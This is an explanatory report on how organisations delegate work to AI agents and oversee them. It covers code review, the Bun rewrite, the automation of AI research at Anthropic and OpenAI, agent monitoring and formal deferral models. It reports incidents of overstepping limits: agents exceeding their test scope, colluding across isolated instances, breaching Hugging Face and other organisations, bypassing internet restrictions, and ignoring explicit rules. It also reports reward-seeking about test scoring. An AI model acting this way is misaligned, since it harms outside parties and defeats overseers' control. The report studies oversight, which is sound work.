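Mitchell and colleagues propose that agents ask reviewers for fewer decisions and make them think more about each one. The agent could act freely within set limits, present related changes together and leave mechanical checks to other software. When a decision needs a person, the reviewer could write down what the change should do before looking at the agent's version, much as a radiologist can read a mammogram before seeing the software's score. This takes time, and the paper cites early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

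Mitchell and colleagues suggest measures that employers would have to take: regular work without AI, enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and reviewers who do not benefit from approving the work. They also warn against rewarding volume. The company that He and colleagues studied did so by using merged pull requests as its measure of success, which meant that a reviewer who delayed a doubtful change also slowed progress toward the target.

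The most informative proposal is to plant known errors in agents' work and count how many a reviewer catches, which approval rates don't show. Airports do the same with images of weapons in baggage X-rays. Judging one reviewer takes many planted errors. If a reviewer caught 16 out of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. As with doctors' detection rates, pooling results across reviewers would give a useful figure sooner. The company would also need a reliable way to remove the planted errors that nobody caught. Mitchell and colleagues add that employers could misuse such monitoring to rate staff, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better.

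### The port of Bun and what tests can check

Some companies have delegated far more than a reviewer could read. Bun is a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the language Zig and was worried about its crashes. In 2026 he used AI agents to port it to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that cause crashes. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025. Sumner discloses this in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) and says he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

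The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes Sumner's count of 535,496 lines in the old version, excluding comments, and his estimate that a small team would need a full year to rewrite it, during which users would see no improvement. He therefore decided to spend a week testing whether the model could do it. He discussed the job with Claude for about three hours before any coding began. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) lists trial runs and adversarial review, in which a reviewer looks for faults, among Sumner's methods.

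Nobody could read half a million lines closely in a few weeks. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need more than 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. Sumner's expertise therefore had to go mainly into preparing the work and designing the checks.

A port is easier to check than most software projects, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Engineers can run both versions on the same input and compare the results. But tests cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test. The old version presumably passed its own tests and still crashed, so passing them again would not prove that the port had fixed the crashes. Rust's compiler also checks for memory errors, except where programmers have told it to allow unsafe operations, but it can't detect safe code that does the wrong thing.

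Real use has provided further evidence. According to Sumner, versions of Claude Code released since 17 June use the Rust port, which starts 10% faster on Linux, and "barely anyone noticed". Willison found a Bun version number in his copy of Claude Code that was newer than any official release, which supports the claim that the port was already in use. Few complaints are a good sign, but Claude Code probably uses only some of Bun's features, and other programs may rely on behaviour that it doesn't use.

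Tests and smooth operation can't show whether the Bun team understands the new code well enough to repair it without an agent. Sumner started Bun in 2021 and had about five years to learn how the Zig version failed. The team can learn how the Rust version fails in the same way, but only if they trace some faults themselves instead of handing every one to an agent.

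## AI laboratories: delegating research to their own agents

The companies that make coding agents also use them to build their next models. Anthropic and OpenAI now give agents much of the coding and experimentation in their AI research, and both have published figures on how much they delegate. Individual researchers choose many of the tasks, while the company controls which computers and networks the agents can reach. The company's choice also affects outsiders. In 2026, agents from both companies got into other organisations' systems.

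### What it means for Claude to lead research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research its model Claude does. The index uses a scale from AL0 to AL5 that the research group Epoch AI developed. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes four of the levels.

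| Level | How the work gets done |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People work without AI |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI may do large portions of a task under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution with no person involved |

Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3, where Claude collaborates, or AL4, where it leads, so Claude was collaborating on roughly two thirds of the work. None of the work had reached AL5.

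AL4 resembles supervisory control, but the scale measures how much of the work AI does rather than how much authority it has. If a researcher asks Claude to design and run an experiment, the task may count as AL4 whether the researcher checks every line of code or only skims the summary. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the 26% how much of Claude's work researchers use without checking it properly.

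Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages. Suppose Claude led 20% of the work and the rating model labelled all of that correctly, but also mislabelled 7.5% of the rest as AL4. The index would then show 26% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.075 = 0.26). With that error rate, it would have shown at least 7.5% in February, but it showed under 1%. A constant tendency to overrate Claude therefore can't explain the rise.

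The model's ratings could differ between the two months partly because the records changed, for example if staff began to describe their work differently or agents began to write more of the records. Anthropic could check this by asking researchers to rate a random sample of tasks from both months without seeing the model's ratings.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

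By mid-August, agents at OpenAI's research organisation were running for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for each day a person worked. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full day to the total.

OpenAI reports that people intervened at least once in more than half of its agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. It doesn't separate trivial clarifications from ideas that rescued the whole task. It also used AI to classify the outcomes and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Still, the agents needed people for much of this work, and OpenAI reports that they need more steering as tasks get more complex.

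High-level planning accounted for very little of what the agents wrote. They did much better at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Since faults are often unfamiliar, this is some evidence that the agents have adaptive expertise. The human experts may lose some of their own because they now hear about fewer faults.

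### Kirgis and colleagues on open-ended research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents handle a research question when nobody has specified the steps, which neither company's figures measure. The study gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so they could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote those papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agents' papers as they would grade conference submissions.

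One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when data in tables has shifted away from what a model is suited to, which is one source of brittleness. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, web access and a separate budget for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Before the study, nine of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

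The agents gave up on good ideas too early. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after weak tests on small handmade or synthetic datasets. They finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

The agents also had plenty of warning. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to get their drafts reviewed by other AI systems, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. Its final reviews raised many of the same objections that the human graders did. In one, it pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not show that nothing else would work, and the human grader criticised the same leap. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to redesign the research.

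On research design, the agents fell short of adaptive expertise. They had the information they needed to notice the problem but did not find a suitable response. In engineering they noticed problems and responded suitably, perhaps because a repaired machine starts working again, whereas a better research question produces no such sign of success. The AI reviewer's judgement is less impressive than it looks, because it rejected every draft and might have rejected a good one too.

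Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the results don't seem limited to one model. Both companies have since released stronger models, though. On narrower tasks, agents have improved quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a test in which AI systems reproduce the results of published papers from the original code and data. The systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost no room left to improve 15 months later.

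### METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic

Kirgis and colleagues note that nobody knows how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research. A company might improve its models a great deal just by delegating well-specified work. The best outside evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff for 11 weeks.

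METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to three times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty. On a simple reading, without that help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

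The staff METR interviewed said that most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers and little from AI working alone. A laboratory can therefore speed up a lot while its people still make the important decisions. METR had already raised this possibility in May, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case on automated research, partly because the company overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

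Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence, and even if the estimate is right, the company's overall gain could be much smaller. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work on a new model 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The total time falls to 0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12, or about 0.50 of the original, so the overall pace only doubles. This illustrates Amdahl's law, under which the slow parts of a process limit the benefit of speeding up the others. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the slow part at Anthropic.

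METR's estimate has weaknesses too. It relies on benchmarks whose tasks are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

A company that delegates a task to an agent must also decide what the agent may do to complete it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test went far beyond their authorised scope and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

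METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

Oversight was slow as well. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage of it, the attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI, which had delegated the work to the agents, only worked out that they were probably responsible on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

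Anthropic disclosed a similar problem at the end of July. Its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

These incidents complicate the idea that moving adaptive expertise into the machine makes an organisation safer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were resourceful in handling an unfamiliar problem, which made their mistake about the limits of their task much more harmful. A less capable agent would probably have failed the test and stopped. Even the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ignored some explicit rules, such as a page limit and a minimum time for exploration. The causes may have been quite different, but an owner has little reason to trust an agent with more important limits if it ignores a page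 limit.

### Paused training and a shelved release

On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that ran its agents' training environments, then restored it with many more restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI extended its monitoring and began to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. By early September some work had resumed under tighter controls, but other work was still paused.

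OpenAI added more restrictions on 7 August, after early evidence that its model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, researchers used 59.2% less computing power for Astra-class models and 17.2% more for other models. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease, which implies that the total fell by about 2%. The restrictions therefore did little to reduce the amount of research, but moving it to less capable models may still have made it safer.

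OpenAI then had to pause again. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent got around limits on its internet access during training on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a pause on all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

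Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer, but it kept producing new models. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic finished training at least one of them after 12 September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

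### How Anthropic monitors 30,000 agents

At any one time in August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform. Nobody could approve every action, and users who see too many approval requests tend to stop reading them, so Anthropic uses software, an online monitor, to check each action before the agent carries it out. That month, the monitor blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000.

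Another monitor looks at what agents have already done, partly to find behaviour that develops gradually across several of them. This seems a sensible precaution after the July attack, in which hundreds of agents worked together. The monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to people.

This arrangement is escalation on a very large scale, and it depends on software to detect the bad cases. Staff who see only the 50 cases can't estimate how many violations the monitors missed, even though those cases may be the ones that need human judgement. They would also have to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts, much as Canada's benefit officers make random checks on low-ranked cases.

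However, random checks are not very good at ruling out rare violations. If staff read 3,000 unflagged transcripts and found no serious violation, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 contained one. With a million such transcripts a week, up to about 1,000 could still contain a serious violation. Anthropic could learn more by planting known violations and counting how many the monitors catch, as Mitchell and colleagues proposed for code review.

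### Outside evaluators and what they can publish

In January, Toner, Beers and colleagues noted in *When AI Builds AI* (2026) that the public evidence on automated research depended on patchy, voluntary company releases. Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed metrics to fill the gap in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), including measures of whether people's ability to oversee the research keeps up with its pace. The companies have since become more open. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that OpenAI will regularly publish accounts of unauthorised AI behaviour, starting with six. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its internal risk teams have.

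METR's assessment shows why such access is useful. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Readers of the public report had no way to discover this. METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models.

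But Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a reply published in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable, but Anthropic could still show the full evidence to a government or a second evaluator in confidence. METR was at least free to state its main conclusions, and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and that some findings depended on the redacted evidence.

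### Whether to slow down

The main argument for slowing down is that oversight may not keep up with research. If models now improve twice as fast, a safeguard that takes six months to test arrives after what used to be a year of progress. OpenAI warns that safety work may not keep pace and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. The newsletter writer thezvi goes further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and wants the laboratories stopped. He expects that recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their own successors, would probably kill everyone if it happened this quickly.

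That forecast depends on the acceleration continuing. METR saw no significant bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and is not confident about them. The weaknesses that Kirgis and colleagues found in agents' research judgement could turn out to be a bottleneck. But these weaknesses offer limited reassurance, since Anthropic appears to have doubled its pace while people still supplied most of that judgement.

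Supporters of continuing point out that agents can also do safety research. OpenAI hopes that agents will help it keep future systems under control and build defences against dangerous ones. In one week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, compared with about 12% of the computing power used for research done by AI. Delegation does not seem to have crowded out safety work there. However, these figures cover a single week and rely on the company's own classification. Anthropic counted work as capabilities research if it served safety and capabilities equally, so the true safety share may be somewhat higher.

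Competition is another reason to continue. Anthropic has argued that one laboratory pausing alone would only change who leads, so it favours a pause that several laboratories in several countries could verify. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Amodei wants government regulation, whereas OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would pace themselves safely. President Trump called the fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

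The competition argument is stronger against stopping research than against restricting what agents may do. A laboratory that denies its agents internet access can still delegate code and experiments to them, so it loses much less ground to competitors than it would in a full pause. OpenAI tried roughly this after July, and in September an agent got around the limits. That suggests a laboratory also needs people who look for ways around the restrictions before an agent finds one, and who have the authority to stop a training run when they discover one.

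Anthropic's written policy on such risks includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thinks the company has already crossed it. McCandlish promised in November that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stands. Until outsiders can see more of the evidence, they have to rely largely on Anthropic's judgement of whether it has crossed the threshold.

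## Formal methods for deciding what to delegate

Most of the organisations in these cases chose what to delegate by judgement, habit or a questionnaire. Formal methods start from numbers instead, such as the machine's error rate and the cost of a review. The simplest are applied to one case at a time, for example to decide whether software should pay a bill or send it to a clerk.

### The rule for a single case

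An organisation should pass a case to an expert when the machine's expected loss on that case exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of review. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) traces the idea to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied classifiers that can decline to answer.

Suppose an error costs 1,000, the expert errs on 1% of cases and a review costs 15. Sending a case to the expert then costs 0.01 × 1,000 + 15 = 25 on average. If the machine has a probability r of getting the case wrong, leaving it with the machine costs 1,000r on average, so the expert should take every case where r is above 2.5%. If staff become scarce, so that each review displaces other useful work and its full cost is 30, the threshold rises to 4%. The machine then keeps the cases where r is between 2.5% and 4%, even though the expert would make fewer errors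 on them.

In general, a case is worth passing to the expert when the machine's risk of error on that case exceeds the expert's error rate plus the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of an error. A machine that errs on 1% of cases overall may still have a 20% risk of error on a few of them, and those are the ones to pass on.

The threshold also depends on which kind of mistake the machine might be making. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, use software that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon. They assign illustrative penalties of 100 for missing a warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction that the water is safe needs review if its chance of being wrong is above 1%, while a prediction that the water is too warm needs review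 only if that chance is above 33%.

If staff can review only a fixed number of cases, they should take those with the largest expected savings. Each extra review is then expected to save less than the one before, and a manager can use these figures to decide whether another reviewer is worth hiring. But this calculation uses a fixed cost per review. When many cases arrive at once, as in the San Francisco power cut, every case sent to an expert also delays the others.

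### How software learns when to defer

The rule requires estimates of the machine's risk and the expert's risk on each case. Learning to defer is a family of methods for training software to compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag train a classifier, which predicts the answer, together with a rejector, which decides whether to use that prediction or ask the expert. They train both on past cases that include the correct answer and the expert's decision.

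Their method treats "defer" as one more possible answer. For each training case, the software minimises

−log p(correct answer) − m × log p(defer),

where p is the probability it assigns to each option, and m is 1 if the expert got the case right and 0 otherwise. With enough data, these probabilities become proportional to the chances that each option is right. Suppose the likeliest answer has a 90% chance of being correct and the expert a 95% chance. The software assigns 0.90 ÷ 1.95 = 46% to the answer and 0.95 ÷ 1.95 = 49% to deferral, so it defers. This version counts only errors, but a designer can add the cost of a review.

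Training the classifier and the rejector together lets the classifier specialise. Suppose an expert is perfect on one group of patients and weak on another. A simple classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and may do badly on each. If it is trained with the rejector, the first group can go to the expert and the classifier can be fitted to the second. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends the theory to a choice among several experts, including when the classifier already exists.

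Deskilling makes the expert worse, and it also makes the deferral rule wrong, because the rule is based on the expert's past record. Suppose the expert's error rate has risen from 1% to 5% since the training data were collected. The right threshold in the earlier example is now 6.5%, but software that still uses 2.5% will send the expert a case that the machine has a 3% chance of getting wrong, at an expected cost of 65 instead of 30.

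More elaborate estimates of the machine's risk don't always help. Yu and colleagues built an estimator from six kinds of signal, including disagreement between models and distance from the training data. It was slightly better than the classifier's own confidence at ranking predictions by how likely they were to be wrong. But deferring with the six-signal estimator cost 0.567 per day and sent 44% of days to review, compared with 0.416 and 31% for confidence alone. Applying a 1% threshold requires distinguishing a risk of 0.5% from one of 2%, and about 1,200 training cases contain too few errors for that.

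### Wrong estimates in unfamiliar conditions

Deferral fails when the software is confidently wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports tests of satellite-image models under conditions such as cloud and motion blur. On average across 15 models, the model made a high-confidence error on 9.9% of the test images after the conditions had altered its internal representation of the image. Lowering the confidence threshold would not have recovered these cases.

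A rejector can also learn to defer the wrong cases. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two learned methods with five that defer when a measure of uncertainty is high. The task was to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. One learned method mostly deferred images that showed the disease, whether or not it was likely to misread them. On images with added visual noise, it consistently deferred those it would have classified correctly and kept those it got wrong. The best uncertainty methods did better, but one of the others performed badly even on ordinary images. The study used a single dataset and tested only two learned methods, so it doesn't show that learned deferral is always worse.

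Software can instead check whether a case resembles its training data. Yu and colleagues added such a check to their river model and applied the model to ten other stations, where it got between 34% and 83% of days wrong. The confidence rule sent at most 36% of days to review, while the new check sent every day at every station. With a perfect reviewer, reviewing every day was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but it leaves no decisions to the model.

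The check detected that the rivers were unfamiliar, but could not identify which predictions were wrong. When the researchers limited reviews to between 10% and 50% of days, the check's advantage largely disappeared. It would also miss a change that left the inputs looking normal. For example, if a new dam released cold water, the weather and river flow might look familiar even though their relation to the water temperature had changed.

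### How authority affects effort

The deferral rule takes the expert's error rate as given. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, let that rate depend on who has authority over the final decision. Their economic model has four main assumptions.

- An organisation and an employee must choose among projects whose value neither knows at first. They partly disagree about which is best.
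- An AI finds the organisation's favourite project with a fixed probability, at no extra cost. Otherwise it finds nothing.
- The employee can also learn what the projects are worth. More effort makes this more likely, but the employee dislikes effort.
- The organisation first gives authority to the AI or the employee, and the employee then chooses how hard to work. Whoever lacks authority reports any findings, which the other side can verify, and whoever has authority decides.

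In an invented example of the effect, the organisation values its own favourite project at 100 and the employee's favourite at 90, while the employee values them at 0.5 and 1 respectively. The AI succeeds 60% of the time. The effort needed to be informed with probability e lowers the employee's payoff by e²/2, so the employee works until e equals the benefit of being informed.

If the employee decides, an informed employee gets a project worth 1, while an uninformed one can expect only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from the AI's suggestion. The benefit of being informed is 0.7, so the employee is informed 70% of the time. If the AI decides, the employee's knowledge matters only in the 40% of cases where the AI finds nothing, so the employee is informed 40% of the time.

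| Who decides | Employee informed | Organisation's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 70% | 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81 |
| AI | 40% | 60 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 90 = 74.4 |
| AI, if effort did not fall | 70% | 60 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 90 = 85.2 |

The organisation should leave the decision with the employee, although giving it to the AI would look better to anyone who assumed that the employee's effort would stay the same. Athey and colleagues call the loss of effort the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

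A more reliable AI can also make the organisation worse off. Without an AI, the employee in this example would always be informed and the organisation would get 90. An AI would have to succeed about 89% of the time to improve on that. The organisation might therefore rationally invest less in reliability than it could, unless it can get close to a perfect AI. In some versions of the model, the organisation gains from an AI whose suggestions the employee dislikes, because the employee then works harder to avoid them.

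These results depend on the employee reacting strongly to incentives. The employee in the example works only to get a preferred project, whereas a radiologist also cares about the patient and may lose their job for being careless. The AI in the basic model never makes a confident mistake, but real systems do. The model also covers only one decision, so skill cannot fade over time. It is not based on data, and the 89% figure comes from the convenient cost formula.

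Its main idea is still plausible, and it concerns reduced effort rather than lost skill, two explanations that the Polish colonoscopy study could not separate. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) quotes Athey as saying that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does parts of their jobs. Rewarding reviewers for finding errors would change their incentive more directly than installing a bad AI.

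### Azevedo's model of autonomy under a limited review budget

In *Minimal Oversight*, the independent researcher Azevedo (2026) studies a workflow rather than single decisions. AI agents produce work, and reviewers correct some of it. Azevedo wants to calculate how much autonomy such a system can sustain and for how long.

The basic model needs four numbers: the share s of the agent's work that is right before review, the share v that reviewers check, the share c of errors they catch in what they check, and the required quality q. The quality delivered is s + (1 − s) × c × v. Reviewers must therefore check at least

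v = (q − s) ÷ ((1 − s) × c).

In Azevedo's example, the agent gets 55% of its work right, reviewers catch 65% of errors and the target is 80%. Review must therefore add 25 percentage points. Checking everything would add 29.25, so reviewers have to check about 85% of the work. Raising the agent's own accuracy to 70% would cut this to about 51%. With the original agent, even checking everything would get only 84% of the work right, so a 90% target would require a better agent, better reviewers or an easier task.

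Azevedo also derives a formula for spreading delegated work across tasks. It gives the most work to tasks the agent gets right about 75% of the time, and less to tasks the agent almost never gets wrong. This is a sensible way to allocate reviewers' attention, since they would find few errors in the safest tasks, but it is an odd rule for how much to delegate, because those tasks seem the best ones to hand over. The result follows from how the model defines the cost of oversight, so organisations should be wary of applying it literally.

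The most useful part of the paper is about what Azevedo calls masking, where reviewers' corrections hide how often an agent is wrong. If an agent gets two thirds of its work right and reviewers catch 70% of the errors, the delivered work is 90% right. Anyone who judges the agent by the delivered work will overrate it by 35%. If the agent then gets worse, so that only half its work is right, but the reviewers improve and catch 80% of the errors, the delivered work is still 90% right. A manager who sees only that figure cannot tell that the agent has got worse, and may give it more authority just as the organisation has come to depend more on its reviewers.

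In this way, correcting outputs can destroy the information needed to judge the machine, the reverse of the masking that Bainbridge described in process plants. The organisation can avoid this loss by keeping the original work and evaluating it. Azevedo recommends recording quality before and after correction at every stage.

To estimate how long a system can run before people must intervene, Azevedo divides its spare quality by the rate at which quality declines. In one example, a partly reconstructed software workflow of 2,400 items, the best achievable quality is 0.86 and the target is 0.75. Azevedo deducts another 0.046 because agents choose among different routes and tools, which makes the work harder to oversee. That leaves 0.064 to spare, so if quality falls by 0.012 per period, the system can run for about 5.3 periods. In simulations the formula overestimated the time by about 20%,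 so a cautious manager would intervene after four periods.

Apart from this workflow, the evidence comes from simulations built on the model's assumptions, so it can show that the formulas are consistent with the model, but not that either describes a real organisation. The weakest assumption is that reviewers catch a fixed share of errors however much they have to review. In the example that requires 85% coverage, if the heavier workload reduced the catch rate from 65% to 55%, even checking everything would deliver only 79.75%, just below the target. Automation bias and fatigue are reasons to expect such a drop, so the formula probably overestimates performance most where it requires the most review.

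### Switching control after a run of errors

A person who supervises one long task has to decide when to take over and when to hand control back. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) studies these decisions for agents whose errors may lead to further errors. For instance, a coding agent that misreads a test may edit the wrong file and then be misled by the result.

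In the model, a project is in one of two modes. In the first, a person directs the work with AI assistance and chooses how much effort to put into checking. In the second, the AI works alone, which is cheaper. Errors follow a Hawkes process, meaning that they arrive at a base rate and each error adds to that rate by an amount that fades with time. The supervisor wants good final quality and steady progress, but has to pay for human work, checking and each switch between modes.

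The supervisor controls how likely a switch is at each moment rather than its exact time, so Yan and colleagues exclude emergencies that need an immediate stop. They train software to choose the switching rate, the checking effort and the work itself based on the recent history of errors.

They first tested whether past errors help predict later ones. For each of two datasets, they fitted a model with a memory of past errors and a matching model without one, then compared the two on data not used for fitting.

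| | AgentLogs | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Coding agents' sessions in five software projects | Agents' attempts at tasks with conflicting goals |
| Test data | 78 sessions with 52 errors | 9,017 decisions with 270 failures |
| Gain in log likelihood from memory | 10.0 | 4.2 per 1,000 decisions |
| 90% interval | 3.0 to 17.6 | 1.9 to 7.0 |

Log likelihood measures how well a model predicted what happened. The AgentLogs figure covers the timing of errors, and is equivalent to making each of the 52 errors about 21% more likely under the model. So memory improved the predictions in both datasets.

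The AgentLogs result is fragile. Only 23 of the 52 errors came after another error in the same session. An earlier split of the data, with 20 errors in the test set, gave a smaller gain that could have been zero. The researchers chose the larger test set after exploring the data, and the error labels are provisional.

Prediction also doesn't establish that one error causes the next. A hard task can produce several unrelated errors. Taking control would then not stop one error from causing another, though a person might still handle the task better. Yan and colleagues cite better evidence of causation from an experiment in which inserting errors into a model's earlier steps made its later steps less accurate. But the effect did not appear in the versions tested with extended reasoning switched on.

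The results on switching come entirely from a simulation. When the AI started in control, the learned policy scored −93.6 on the combined measure of benefits and drawbacks, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in control throughout. When a person started in control, the policy scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for keeping the person in control throughout. Giving the policy a detailed memory of when errors had occurred improved its score in both cases.

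The best amount of human control depended heavily on the model's assumptions. When the AI started in control, people were in charge 0.9% of the time if the effect of past errors on future ones was half its standard value, 46% at the standard value, and 74% at one and a half times that value. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 25% below its standard value to 25% above it cut people's share from 76% to 14%. A company that measured either quantity badly could find support in the model for almost any arrangement.

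The model's weakest assumption is that the supervisor learns of each error as it happens. Reviewers labelled the AgentLogs errors afterwards, sometimes using evidence that appeared only later in the session. If detection is as slow as it was after the attack on Hugging Face, errors can build up before anyone takes over. The model also assumes that checking makes further errors less likely, but the two datasets do not test this.

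### What an organisation would have to measure

Each method needs numbers that few organisations routinely collect.

| Quantity | How to measure it | Likely source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's risk on each case | Compare predicted risks with outcomes, including a random sample of unreviewed cases | Conditions change after the test |
| Expert's error rate | Mix cases with known answers into those passed on | Experts concentrate harder if they notice the test |
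| Cost of a review | Record staff time and the harm from delay at the busiest times | Averages hide surges |
| Machine's accuracy before correction | Keep the original output and have someone evaluate a sample separately | Evaluators see the corrected version |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Plant known errors | Planted errors are easier to spot than real ones |
| Rate of decline | Repeat these measurements at regular intervals | Short periods give unreliable trends |
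| Effect of taking control | Vary at random when people take over similar low-risk tasks | People otherwise take over the hardest tasks |

Without the random sample, an organisation would learn nothing about the cases the machine kept. Anthropic's monitoring of its agents has the same gap. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with a version of this problem in which a language model passes cases to overloaded experts and the system has to learn from delayed and incomplete feedback.

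Samples also have to be large. If 25 of 1,000 sampled cases are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from 1.6% to 3.7%. That range is too wide to determine whether the rate is above or below a 2.5% threshold. A hospital or benefits office with many similar cases could collect enough data, but a team that supervises a few long research projects probably could not.

The expert's error rate must be measured on the cases the machine passes on, because these may be harder than average. In the river study, the software was right about 93% of the time even on the days it sent for review, so a reviewer had to do better than that to improve accuracy. A simulated reviewer who was right 90% of the time reduced overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

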